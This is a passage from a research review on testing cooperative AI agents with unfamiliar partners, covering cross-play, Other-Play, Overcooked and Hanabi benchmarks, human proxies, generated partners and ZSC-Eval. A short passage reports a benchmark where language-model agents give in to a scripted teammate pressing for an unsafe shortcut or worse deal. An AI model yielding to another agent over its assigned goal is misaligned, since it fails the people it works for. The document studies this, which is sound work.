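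Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of starting situation. Their agents share a reward, and each one estimates how much reward is still to come. If the estimates differ widely, the agents may be about to miscoordinate, so the method runs a test from that situation. In most of their experiments, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search. They count a total reward below a threshold as a failure, and acknowledge that this can't separate poor coordination from one agent playing badly. A hand-written pass rule is more specific because it specifies the missing action.

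*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest related test, a set of 240 tasks for language-model agents in small teams. In most of them, a scripted teammate creates one problem, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut, and code checks the outcome. Wu and colleagues compare this teammate to a confederate in a psychology experiment, an actor who behaves the same way with every participant.

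Each model also does the task alone with all the facts, and again in a team where nothing goes wrong. If it fails only when the teammate causes trouble, the trouble is the likely reason. Across 19 models, scores fell by 20 to 47 points when the teammate caused trouble. Knott and colleagues had no such controls, so an agent that failed to take over from an idle partner might also have failed with an active one.

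### When more than one answer is right

Knott and colleagues discarded situations that had no single clearly right response. In one of their state tests, the partner already holds a dish, so the agent should fetch an onion. If the partner held nothing, fetching either a dish or an onion could be right, depending on how the partner likes to play. They found such ambiguous situations relatively rare, but they had started by looking for situations with a clear answer, so ambiguity may be much more common in real games.

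This is a real loss, because conventions matter most in these cases. A suite without them barely tests whether an agent can settle on a shared plan with a stranger, though it can still test what happens afterwards. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, either pot will do at the start, but once a person has filled the bottom one, the agent should serve from it. A test can begin at that point.

Knott and colleagues suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable responses. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) does something similar for cooks who are about to get in each other's way. Experts sorted these situations into those where the agent should adapt, those where the other cook should, and those where either could.

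The negotiation tasks of Wu and colleagues show that a lot can depend on which answer counts as right. The model is told to seek the highest combined score for both sides, while a teammate presses for a different split and threatens to leave. The model earns full marks for reaching the best deal and meeting the task's other criteria, half for holding firm without full success, and none for giving in. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split of some camping supplies, worth 39 points, then accepted the teammate's 37-point version.

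Overall, models that gave in reached a valid deal in 97% of runs, and those deals earned 93% of the best possible combined points. Models that got half marks for holding firm reached a deal in only 61%, and those deals earned 92% of the points. When Wu and colleagues scored these tasks by combined points instead, GPT-6 Astra overtook Gemini 4 Argon for first place among models at their default settings.

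## The case for testing independently trained agents on each other

Someone has to choose which habit to script or which situation to include in a short test, but cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of one training method, requires no such choice. Some researchers define zero-shot coordination in a way that makes cross-play the proper test of it.

### A shared method without a shared plan

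The narrow definition comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Suppose several firms build self-driving cars that will meet in new traffic situations. The firms can agree on a training method, but each has to train its car alone. The problem is to find the method whose separately trained agents work best together.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point with their training partner. But independently trained agents that each settle on one of the nine at random match one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out without prior agreement,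 so a method that leads every agent to it earns 0.9 even when the agents were trained separately.

The Other-Play method uses the *symmetries* of a game, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. It trains two policies to maximize the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a randomly drawn symmetry. Because φ randomly changes which of the nine equal levers the partner picks, the policies can coordinate reliably only on the 0.9 lever.

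Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and can score at most 25. Their basic self-play agents averaged 24.0 with their training partners and 2.5 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.3. Also training the agents to predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.1.

Agents trained separately with the same method can still learn incompatible plans. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues show this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) with a two-round game in which each player picks one of two levers. Matching choices earn a point, mismatched choices lose one, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Matching in the first round is a matter of luck, but players who do match can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching.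 Both plans score equally under the Other-Play training method, so separate runs may learn different ones. Players average half a point per game if they learned the same plan and lose half a point on average if they didn't.

Zero-shot coordination is meant to work without arbitrary agreements between designers, such as a rule for breaking these ties. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that designers share only high-level ideas for a method, not code, settings or random seeds. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

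Most cross-play studies are less strict than this, because they run the same code with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether that inflates a method's scores. They trained Other-Play agents for the card game Yokai with 22 versions of the code, which differed in details such as the number of network layers. After they discarded the 11 versions that played poorly even in self-play, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This is reassuring for Other-Play in Yokai, but every partner was still trained with Other-Play.

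### Scripts as ad hoc teammates

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) had already described a different problem, *ad hoc teamwork*, in which one agent must work with whatever teammates it finds. Some may be old programs that nobody can change, and they need not be aware that they are on a team. If a teammate follows a fixed strategy, as an onion-carrying script does, the agent should learn that strategy and play the best response to it.

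To compare two agents, Stone and colleagues start with a pool of possible teammates. Each must be competent, meaning it belongs to at least one team that can reach a minimum score. They repeatedly draw a team that meets the minimum, remove one member at random, and have each of the two agents take the empty place in turn. The agent with the higher total score is the better teammate for that pool.

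The two problems can call for opposite behaviour. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent trained to do well with self-play agents in the first lever game would choose among the nine 1-point levers, because its partners do. An agent trained for zero-shot coordination would pull the 0.9 lever and score nothing with those partners. Under the narrow definition, neither this nor a low score with a script is a fault, because the partner's designer didn't use the agreed method.

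Yu and colleagues treat ad hoc team play and zero-shot cooperation as two names for one problem. Treutlein and colleagues describe ad hoc teamwork as learning a best response to a distribution of teammates. By that definition, Yu and colleagues' goal of doing well on average with an unknown mix of people is ad hoc teamwork. Part of the dispute over scripts is therefore about terminology. A low score with a script doesn't refute a claim about agents that share a training method, but it may count against a claim about cooperation with people.

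### Users come from no training run

Hu and colleagues also want agents that work with people, and they call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for this. They argue that if agents trained by the same method can't work with each other, they are unlikely to work with agents from a different process, let alone with people. At most, this shows that agents need a good cross-play score to succeed with people. Even that is doubtful, because two agents that have both learned to follow a person's lead might stand waiting for each other.

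A good cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and with a published self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. In cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, the self-play agent had averaged 20.99, about a point below the average for Other-Play agents of the type that people played with. This comparison is rough because the Other-Play agents also differed from the self-play agent in network design. Cross-play ranked the two types of agent correctly but gave little indication of how large the difference would be with people.

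Cross-play between methods partly answers the objection. If A and B are two training methods, the score is the average of J(π_A, π_B) over separately trained agents, with each agent taking both positions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports this measure, with partners from a mixture of other methods, alongside ordinary cross-play. But the evaluator has to choose those other methods, much as they would have to choose the scripts.

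### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions?

Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of a low cross-play score: training may have produced poor policies, the policies may be good but fail in unfamiliar situations, or the two agents may follow incompatible conventions. Only the last is a coordination problem in the strict sense.

The Button Game separates the last two causes. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob sees only which of 2N light bulbs comes on, and has to guess the animal. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog, whichever button Alice presses. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

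Suppose Alice always presses button 3 during training. Bob then sees only bulbs 6 and 7 light up, and learns what to guess for those two. If a new Alice presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up and Bob's guess is arbitrary, even though the game doesn't require them to agree on anything. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately by self-play. The agents succeeded with their training partners but failed with partners from other pairs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

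*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a signalling game in which more varied training would not have been enough. Alice conveys a number from 1 to 4 by choosing one of four letters, and each pair invents its own code. Even if Bob has seen all four letters many times, he may misread a new Alice until he learns her code.

To find out which cause matters in the kitchen, Gessler and colleagues trained twenty self-play agents for each of the five original layouts, ten in the ordinary way and ten with *state augmentation*.

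1. Before training, all the policies play games with one another.
2. The researchers save every tenth state from these games.
3. Each policy trains by self-play, but every episode starts from a saved state drawn at random.
4. The cycle of playing, saving and training runs ten times, with the same total amount of training as for the ordinary agents.

Different policies never train together, so they can't develop a shared convention through practice, but they do learn to continue from situations that other agents created. The table gives average scores with the agent's own training partner and in cross-play.

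| Layout | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: cross-play | Augmented: own partner | Augmented: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts already had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In the other three, cross-play scores rose by 55 to 102 points, and no pairing still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests state coverage and is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

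The result is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. Gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain. The Coordination Ring gap is partly due to some augmented agents discovering faster ways to play with their own partners. Clashing conventions may explain some of the remaining gaps.

The saved states also came from the same ten agents that were later tested together. Each agent had therefore practised in situations its test partners tend to create, which it could not have done for a real stranger. Because all ten trained from the same collection of states, they may also have developed similar habits. The experiment is better evidence about why self-play agents fail than about how to prepare them for strangers.

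### What state coverage implies for scripts

A script that keeps putting onions on the counters soon clutters the kitchen in a way that an agent trained with efficient partners has rarely seen. If the agent then scores badly, it may be unable to adapt to an unhelpful partner, or only unable to play in a cluttered kitchen. HSP's lead with such scripts in Counter Circuit is ambiguous in the same way, because practice with the odd partners in its pool may have taught the agent to handle clutter rather than to recognise what a partner is doing.

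Gessler and colleagues tested cross-play, not scripted partners, so applying their finding to scripts is an inference. An experiment with three agents could check it. The first agent trains in the usual way. The second uses the same method and amount of training, but many of its episodes start with onions scattered at random on the counters, and it never trains with the script. The third trains with the script itself, to show what score is possible. If the second agent does nearly as well with the script as the third, the first agent's problem was poor state coverage. If the second does no better than the first, the problem is in responding to the partner.

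An agent that freezes is a bad partner for a user, whatever the cause. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, and found that putting plates on several counters was enough to stop them. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down, although they could still carry out every step needed for a soup. This happened even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, where ordinary self-play agents in the table above lose only 2 points when they change partners. The agents in the table are different ones, but the contrast suggests that cross-play can miss this fault, because none of the partners leaves plates on several counters.

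The remedy depends on the cause. An agent with poor state coverage needs more varied starting situations, perhaps taken from human play, as Knott and colleagues tried. An agent that can't respond to its partner needs different partners or a different way of learning.

### A kitchen that requires coordination

In the original game, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so each can work out a good joint plan from the current state and do its own part. They fail only if they pick clashing plans at the same time. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that planning from the current state is no longer enough. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, the required recipe varies at random, and the cooks can start in random places. An indicator shows the recipe, but in the new test layouts only one cook can see it. The cooks can lose 20 points for a wrong delivery.

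The test layouts are of three kinds, each with a simpler and a harder version.

- *Grounded Coordination.* The informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other cook, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty with a private code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which a stranger can't read.
- *Test-Time Protocol Formation.* There is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can settle on a code during the game.
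- *Demo Cook.* There is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook has to show the recipe through the ingredients it puts in the pot.

State augmentation helped little in most of these layouts. In the simpler Grounded Coordination kitchen, augmented agents scored 156 with their training partners and −17 in cross-play. The exception was the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, where augmentation raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, so state coverage still matters there. Other-Play and FCP also performed badly with partners they hadn't trained with, and Gessler and colleagues concluded that the field needed new algorithms.

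### Programs written by coding agents

A general improvement in language models turned out to be enough for zero-shot coordination. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a language model with ordinary programming tools writes a policy as a computer program. It has two hours to revise the program and can test it only in self-play. Its instructions are to write a policy that works with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. Each of six separate runs uses a differently worded prompt. The finished programs play without further help from the model.

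The table gives cross-play scores. The "best earlier method" is the highest scorer among MEP, GAMMA (which trains with partners produced by a generative model), and the methods Gessler and colleagues tested.

| Layout | Self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 (state augmentation) | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 (Other-Play) | 211 | 203 |
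| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 (FCP) | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 83 (MEP) | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 7 (GAMMA) | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 23 (FCP) | 177 | 218 |

The set-up is close to what Treutlein and colleagues proposed, since the runs share a general aim but no code. The choice of aim matters, because when Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The working notes also show that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its own program, so hand-written partners were used even in a method judged by cross-play.

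Programs written by different models also worked together. In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did with partners of its own kind. This partly answers the objection that strangers won't share a training method. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so their programs may cooperate in similar ways. Memorization of the benchmark is unlikely to be the main reason the programs worked well together. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, and its programs also coordinated well in two new ones. In one of these, Block Grid, they scored 66 in cross-play, compared with 31 for self-play agents.

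Chirra and colleagues call good cross-play necessary but not sufficient. They also doubt the value of testing with an arbitrary set of unseen partners, because varied, unseen partners aren't necessarily similar to those an agent will meet in use. For Hanabi, they therefore chose outside partners with a link to people. They used a pair of bots trained on human games and the Will-Hanabi bot, which Hanabi enthusiasts developed to follow conventions used by human players.

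| Method | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a strong bonus for randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

The method with the best cross-play score has the lowest scores with both kinds of outside partner. The Will-Hanabi column is not a fair comparison of skill, though, because the bot uses a code that a newcomer can't guess and the language models already knew much of it, earning 83% to 89% of the points in a quiz on the conventions. The first two rows of the middle column are a fairer comparison, because neither method learns from text. Off-Belief Learning, which limits the hidden meanings that agents can read into past moves, scores 0.6 points lower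 than the other method in cross-play but 8 points higher with the bots trained on human games.

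## The case for partners that resemble the expected users

Chirra and colleagues chose bots trained on human games because they wanted test partners with some link to people. Other researchers mainly require that test partners resemble those the agent will meet in use, so in their view a care robot and a football-playing agent need different tests. Wang and colleagues state the goal as the highest average return with partners drawn from Π_test, the set of partners the agent may meet after training. Nobody has that set, so researchers have to build a substitute.

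Designers can choose a representative set of test partners, in which each habit is as common as it is among users. The average score then predicts how well the agent will do in use. Or they can choose partners for coverage, with at least one for every important habit. Low scores then show which users the agent would fail, but the average is a poor predictor of performance in use because rare habits count as much as common ones.

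### Imitating recorded players

The most direct substitute for a human partner is a human proxy, a model trained to imitate how people play. Behaviour cloning trains the model on pairs of situation *s* and action *a* from recorded games, without using the game score. It minimizes the average of −log π(a | s), which is small when the model gives a high probability to the actions people took.

Imitation can fail in at least two ways. First, a small mistake can take the model into a situation that no recording contains, which makes further mistakes more likely. This is probably why the proxies of Carroll and colleagues walked into each other. Second, one model has to imitate many people. Suppose half of the recorded players mostly fill pots and the other half mostly deliver soup. A model whose only input is the current situation has no information about which kind of player to imitate, so it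 mixes the two styles in every game, unlike any of the recorded players.

Yu and colleagues' comparison of work shares fits this explanation. A player who places 18 of 24 onions and serves 2 of 8 soups, for example, has shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The proxies covered only part of the range of shares found among people. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when they used a neural network to map playing styles.

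Imitation may not be the only cause of the narrow range. Two copies of one model tend to split the work evenly in a symmetrical kitchen, while two people with different habits may not. The two shares also don't measure routes or timing, so a proxy could match people on both shares and still move in ways that no person would.

### Stronger proxies for Hanabi

Proxies can be much better than this when there is more data. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi proxies on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 games per kitchen. The Hanabi proxies also have a memory, so they can use the game's whole history to choose the next action.

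Even with this much data, imitation alone produced brittle players. A Hanabi team that makes three mistakes scores zero, and the three-player imitation models scored zero this way in most of their games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which each model improves through self-play but is penalized for departing from human habits. This stage minimizes (1 − λ)L + λD, where L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, D measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those of the imitation model, and λ balances the two. The table shows self-play results before and after this stage.

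| Proxy | Average score, imitation only | Average score, final | Zero-score games, imitation only | Zero-score games, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 19.6 | 22.6 | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| Two players, second | 19.0 | 23.0 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| Three players, first | 5.2 | 20.9 | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| Three players, second | 7.3 | 21.2 | 66.0% | 0.2% |

The final proxies still play much like the people in the data. In two-player games held out of training, the proxies' most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time, 3 points below one imitation model and 8 points below the other. The person's action was among the proxy's four most likely in 95% of cases. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%.

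The proxies may still not resemble human players in general. The second stage rewards good play, so it may remove typical human mistakes. The training data may also contain few bad games, since no game in the published sample of 1,858 two-player games scored below 13. All the games follow the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies popular on the website, so the proxies represent one community of players. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies in games with people, a test they call the ultimate validation.

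The test does guard against agents that have practised with the proxies, which stay on a server. A researcher has to register an experiment in advance to get a single run of 1,000 games. Off-Belief Learning also scored well without human data, averaging 21.0 with the two-player proxies, which averaged 22.8 with copies of themselves. An imitation agent trained only on the published games averaged 2.1. Overcooked is easier to imitate, but this result shows how poor a partner a model can be when it has learned from few recordings.

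### Generating new partners from recordings

Unlike a behaviour-cloning model, which is a single partner, a *generative model* can produce many partners. GAMMA, the method of Liang and colleagues, builds such a model from recorded games.

1. An encoder network reads a player's recorded game and summarizes the style of play in a list of 16 numbers, *z*.
2. A decoder network predicts the player's next action from *z* and the game so far.
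3. The two networks train together to predict actions well, with a penalty that keeps the values of *z* close to a standard normal distribution.
4. To create a partner, the researcher draws a new *z* at random, and the decoder plays a whole game with it.

Because *z* is fixed throughout a game, one partner can mostly fill pots and another mostly deliver, so the model does not have to blend the two styles. Drawing values of *z* between those of recorded players can also produce styles that are not in the recordings.

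The recordings can come from people or from trained policies. Human games are scarce, so Liang and colleagues also combined the two sources. They trained the model on 100,000 simulated games, adjusted it with the human games, and then drew *z* from a normal distribution centred on the average *z* of the human games. This centres the distribution on human players but does not fit its spread to them. If players fall into two distinct groups, the centre may lie between them, where there are few players.

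GAMMA uses these partners for training rather than testing, but its results give some indication of whether the partners resemble people. Liang and colleagues had 80 people play with agents trained in nine ways. The table gives average scores in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a version that also has tomatoes.

| What the ego agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
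|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26 | 34 |
| Partners generated from the FCP pool | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi pool | 57 | 27 |
| Partners generated from the CoMeDi pool | 72 | 35 |
| MEP pool | 76 | 64 |
| Partners generated from the MEP pool | 81 | 88 |
| Imitation model of people | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from human games | 60 | 78 |
| Partners generated from both the MEP pool and human games | 91 | 93 |

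Generated partners raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though the MEP gain in Counter Circuit could be due to chance. The combined method did best in both kitchens, but its lead over the imitation model in Multi-strategy Counter is not statistically significant. These results show that practicing with generated partners helps a policy play with people. The results are weaker evidence that the generated partners behave like people, because varied practice can help even if nobody plays like the practice partners.

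The low CoMeDi scores in the right-hand column show the main weakness of the approach. The CoMeDi pool contained no strategy that used tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't use them either. Liang and colleagues describe this as "garbage in, garbage out". A script doesn't have this problem, because its author can write a partner that cooks with tomatoes without having recorded one.

Liang and colleagues also warn against using proxies to evaluate agents that trained with an imitation model, because such agents can learn to exploit quirks that imitation models share. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with an imitation model scored about the same as the combined method when each played with a held-out proxy, but with people it scored 54 and the combined method scored 91.

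### Preferences added to the game reward

ZSC-Eval, the toolkit of Wang and colleagues, needs no recordings. It assumes that a reward function can describe what each future partner wants, and it trains partners on rewards of the form

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here r is the game reward, and the rest is a weighted sum of events, as in HSP. For example, taking an onion from the dispenser can be worth −20, 0 or 10 points. Each weight is at most 20 in absolute value, and at most three are nonzero. The policy that learns alongside each partner, on the game reward alone, serves as an approximate best response to that partner.

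Wang and colleagues keep the game reward so that partners won't sabotage the task, and limit the number of preferences to rule out unusual behaviour. Both choices make the partners more like a cooperative person with a few strong likes and dislikes. They also make the test more forgiving, because a helpful partner can cover up a weakness in the ego agent that a script would expose. Suppose three tomatoes have cooked and the ego agent stands idle. A partner who likes handling tomatoes but also earns points for soup has a reason to fetch a dish and serve the soup. The Tomato Placement script never will, so the pair scores nothing unless the ego agent does.

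The safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the game reward can count either in full or at a tenth of its value. At a tenth, a soup worth 20 points earns the partner 2, while each onion it takes from the dispenser may earn 10. Such a partner has little incentive to deliver soup and might end up behaving much like the Onion Everywhere script. A later check removes the hopeless cases by requiring that a partner and its best response can complete a delivery.

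Unlike a scripted partner, a trained partner may have picked up a private convention as well as the intended preference, because it learned together with a single other policy. A low score could then come from either the convention or the preference.

### Different partners, same best response

Random draws of the weights can produce many partners that test the same skill. For example, one cook might take onions from the dispenser to the pot by the shortest route, while another first collects them on a counter. Their behaviour differs, but the best response to both is to fetch dishes and deliver soup. A test set with ten such cooks would mostly measure how well the ego agent delivers soup.

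Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners whose best responses differ, a criterion they call *best-response diversity*. For each candidate *i*, they record a vector θᵢ of how often each event occurs for its best response. They then look for the set of candidates whose matrix K, with entries K_ij = θᵢ · θⱼ, has the largest determinant. The determinant is the square of the volume that the vectors span, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions.

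In a small example, the two events counted are onions placed and soups delivered. If two best responses both have counts of (0, 8), the determinant is 64 × 64 − 64 × 64 = 0, and the second candidate adds nothing. If one has (0, 8) and the other (24, 0), the determinant is 64 × 576 = 36,864.

The measure ignores differences in skill, since counts of (0, 4) and (0, 8) also give zero. Wang and colleagues compensate by adding an earlier snapshot of each chosen partner, one that scores about half as much with the same best response. The determinant is also zero for any set with more members than there are event types, so a short list of events limits how many partners the method can tell apart. With raw counts, frequent events affect the measure more than rare ones.

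In the kitchens, this procedure started from up to 194 candidates and produced test sets of 20 or 30 partners. Wang and colleagues found more varied behaviour in these sets than in human proxies or self-play pools, but they measured variety with the same event counts that guided the selection, so the comparison favours their method. In the tests, ego agents fell further short of the best possible score with the more skilled half of the partners than with the less skilled half, a difference that average scores tend to hide.

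### How scripts compare with other partners

Wang and colleagues rate the kinds of partner that researchers use. In their ratings, "unseen" means that the partners differ from the training partners, and "suited to deployment" means that they can match the partners the agent will meet in use.

| Partner | Cost | Ease of extension | Unseen | Diverse | Suited to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
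| People | High | Not rated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human proxies | Medium | Weak | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agents | Low | Strong | No | No | No |
| Agents from other zero-shot methods | Low | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Rule-based specialists (scripts) | High | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random agents | Low | Strong | Yes | No | No |
| ZSC-Eval partners | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scripts get the same three "yes" marks as people, and rate below ZSC-Eval only on cost and ease of extension. How much these disadvantages matter depends on the game. In Overcooked, the scripts are simple rules, while ZSC-Eval may train nearly 200 pairs of policies. But in a football game where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, Wang and colleagues only had to list rewards for events such as passes and shots, and writing a competent player by hand would take much more work.

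The "yes" marks are less certain. Wang and colleagues say that hand-written rules may not be diverse enough in complex environments. A partner can also be unseen to some ego agents but not to others. Random agents get a "yes", although FCP trains with untrained networks, and the ZSC-Eval partners get a "yes", although HSP builds half of its training pool in much the same way. HSP ranked first in 13 of the 27 Overcooked comparisons and MEP in 8. Some of that lead may come from HSP's practice with similar partners, so the comparison may not be fair to the other methods.

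The score is hardest to justify as a prediction of performance in deployment. A designer picks the events and their possible weights, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the events are hard to list completely and may not represent real partners. For example, their list for Overcooked has no weight for taking a tomato, so a preference for tomatoes can be represented only indirectly, as a dislike of onions. The selection step then favours varied partners over common ones. The average score therefore does not estimate how the agent would do with typical users, even if the methods rank in nearly the same order as they do with people.

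Recorded games could help testers weight the partners to better reflect real users. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating from human data which hidden rewards are common, so that building HSP's training pool takes fewer resources. A tester could use the same estimate to decide how much weight to give each partner.

### Current practice

The ZSC-Eval procedure was still in use in October 2026, when *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* applied it to kitchens where each cook sees only the nearby squares. The paper introduces PIP, an agent that estimates where an unseen partner is and what it will do next.

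One of the two kitchen games, Burrito, has nine preferences in three groups of three. Each candidate partner likes or dislikes each of the three tasks in one group. For example, one group covers plating food, washing plates and delivering dishes, and each task gives the partner 20 extra points or takes away 30. Each group has eight combinations, which makes 24 candidates, and the selection step picks 12 of them for each layout. For Overcooked, 60 candidates come from a version of Wang and colleagues' list that includes taking tomatoes, and the selection step again keeps 12. It also divides each event count by the highest count among the candidates, so frequent events no longer dominate the selection. The ego agent plays ten games with each partner.

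PIP had the highest average score in all four Burrito layouts. In the Open layout it scored 249, while the next-best method scored 166. In the layout that forces the cooks to cooperate, it scored 25.4 and the runner-up 24.0, a gap much smaller than the margin of error. These figures are averages over all 12 partners, so they don't show whether PIP does better with every kind of partner or much better with a few. A separate test with 66 people gives more direct evidence about users. PIP scored highest of the three agents, and people ranked it first most often.

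In the mining game, from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent tests, the partners are instead the three official bots, with 100 games for each. PIP averaged 214 and GAMMA 171. Since the bots come with the benchmark, the researchers could not tailor them to their own method. But three bots represent few playing habits, and they play general social roles rather than imitating a particular group of users.

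## How unfamiliar the scripts are, and to which methods

The bots in the mining game came with the benchmark, but Yu and colleagues wrote the Overcooked scripts and also built HSP, the method that did best with those scripts. They say they made sure that the scripts are "strictly different" from the policies in HSP's pool, and they support this with a measure of distance. They did not measure how far the scripts are from the pools of FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, which also affects whether the comparison was fair.

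### The event-based difference

Each partner π plays with HSP's finished agent, and ECₖ(π) is the average number of times event *k* occurs in those games. The set Π contains HSP's partners with hidden rewards and the scripts. The event-based difference of a partner π′ is its distance from its nearest neighbour in that set:

D(π′) = min over all other π″ in Π of Σₖ cₖ · |ECₖ(π′) − ECₖ(π″)|

The constant cₖ is presumably the same as in the filter for HSP's pool, one divided by the highest count of event *k*.

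Suppose there are three events, with highest counts of 24 tomatoes put in pots, 24 onions put in pots and 4 soups delivered. A script that only handles tomatoes has counts of (24, 0, 0). One trained partner pots tomatoes and has counts of (18, 0, 2), while another pots onions and has (0, 24, 4). The script's distance from the first is 6/24 + 0/24 + 2/4 = 0.75, and its distance from the second is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Its event-based difference is the smaller of the two, 0.75.

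The table gives the averages that Yu and colleagues report.

| Kitchen | HSP's trained partners | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Distant Tomato | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Many Orders | 0.55 | 1.00 |

In every kitchen, the scripts are further from their nearest neighbour than the trained partners are. The margin in Coordination Ring is only 0.13, equivalent to a single event differing by 13% of its highest count. The margin in Distant Tomato is 1.20, but that kitchen has a longer list of events, and some of them overlap. One tomato dropped in a pot can count as a tomato placement, a viable placement and an optimal placement, so part of the 1.90 may come from counting the same habit several times.

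### What the distances leave out

A script's nearest neighbour may be another script. This can only make the reported figure too small, so it doesn't weaken the claim that the scripts differ from HSP's trained partners.

A more serious gap is that Π leaves out the MEP snapshots that make up half of HSP's pool. In Asymmetric Advantages, many efficient cooks spend much of their time carrying onions, so the Onion Placement script could behave much like one of those snapshots. The figures are also averages, so one very unusual script could make the set look unfamiliar even if another script resembles a trained partner.

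A script's distances from other partners also depend on the choice of HSP's agent as the other cook. A script can keep putting tomatoes in pots only if somebody empties the pots. HSP's agent serves the tomato soups, whereas FCP's agent spoils them and leaves the pots blocked, so the same script would have a much lower tomato count with FCP's agent.

The largest omission is the baselines' pools. In the example above, removing the partner who likes tomatoes raises the script's distance from 0.75 to 3, although the script hasn't changed. Something like this probably happened in Distant Tomato, where FCP's pool cooked only onion soup. The evidence for MEP and TrajDiv is indirect. In games with people, the agents trained on those pools never chose to place tomatoes, even in a pot that already held some.

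### The scripts beside HSP's training rewards

HSP draws each event's weight uniformly at random from a short list, so we can calculate how often a draw favours behaviour close to a script's habit. The last column below gives the expected number of such draws among the 36, before the filter removes half of the resulting partners.

| Script | Related weights in HSP's draws | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
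| Onion Placement (onion kitchens) | 10 points for each onion put in a pot | 12 |
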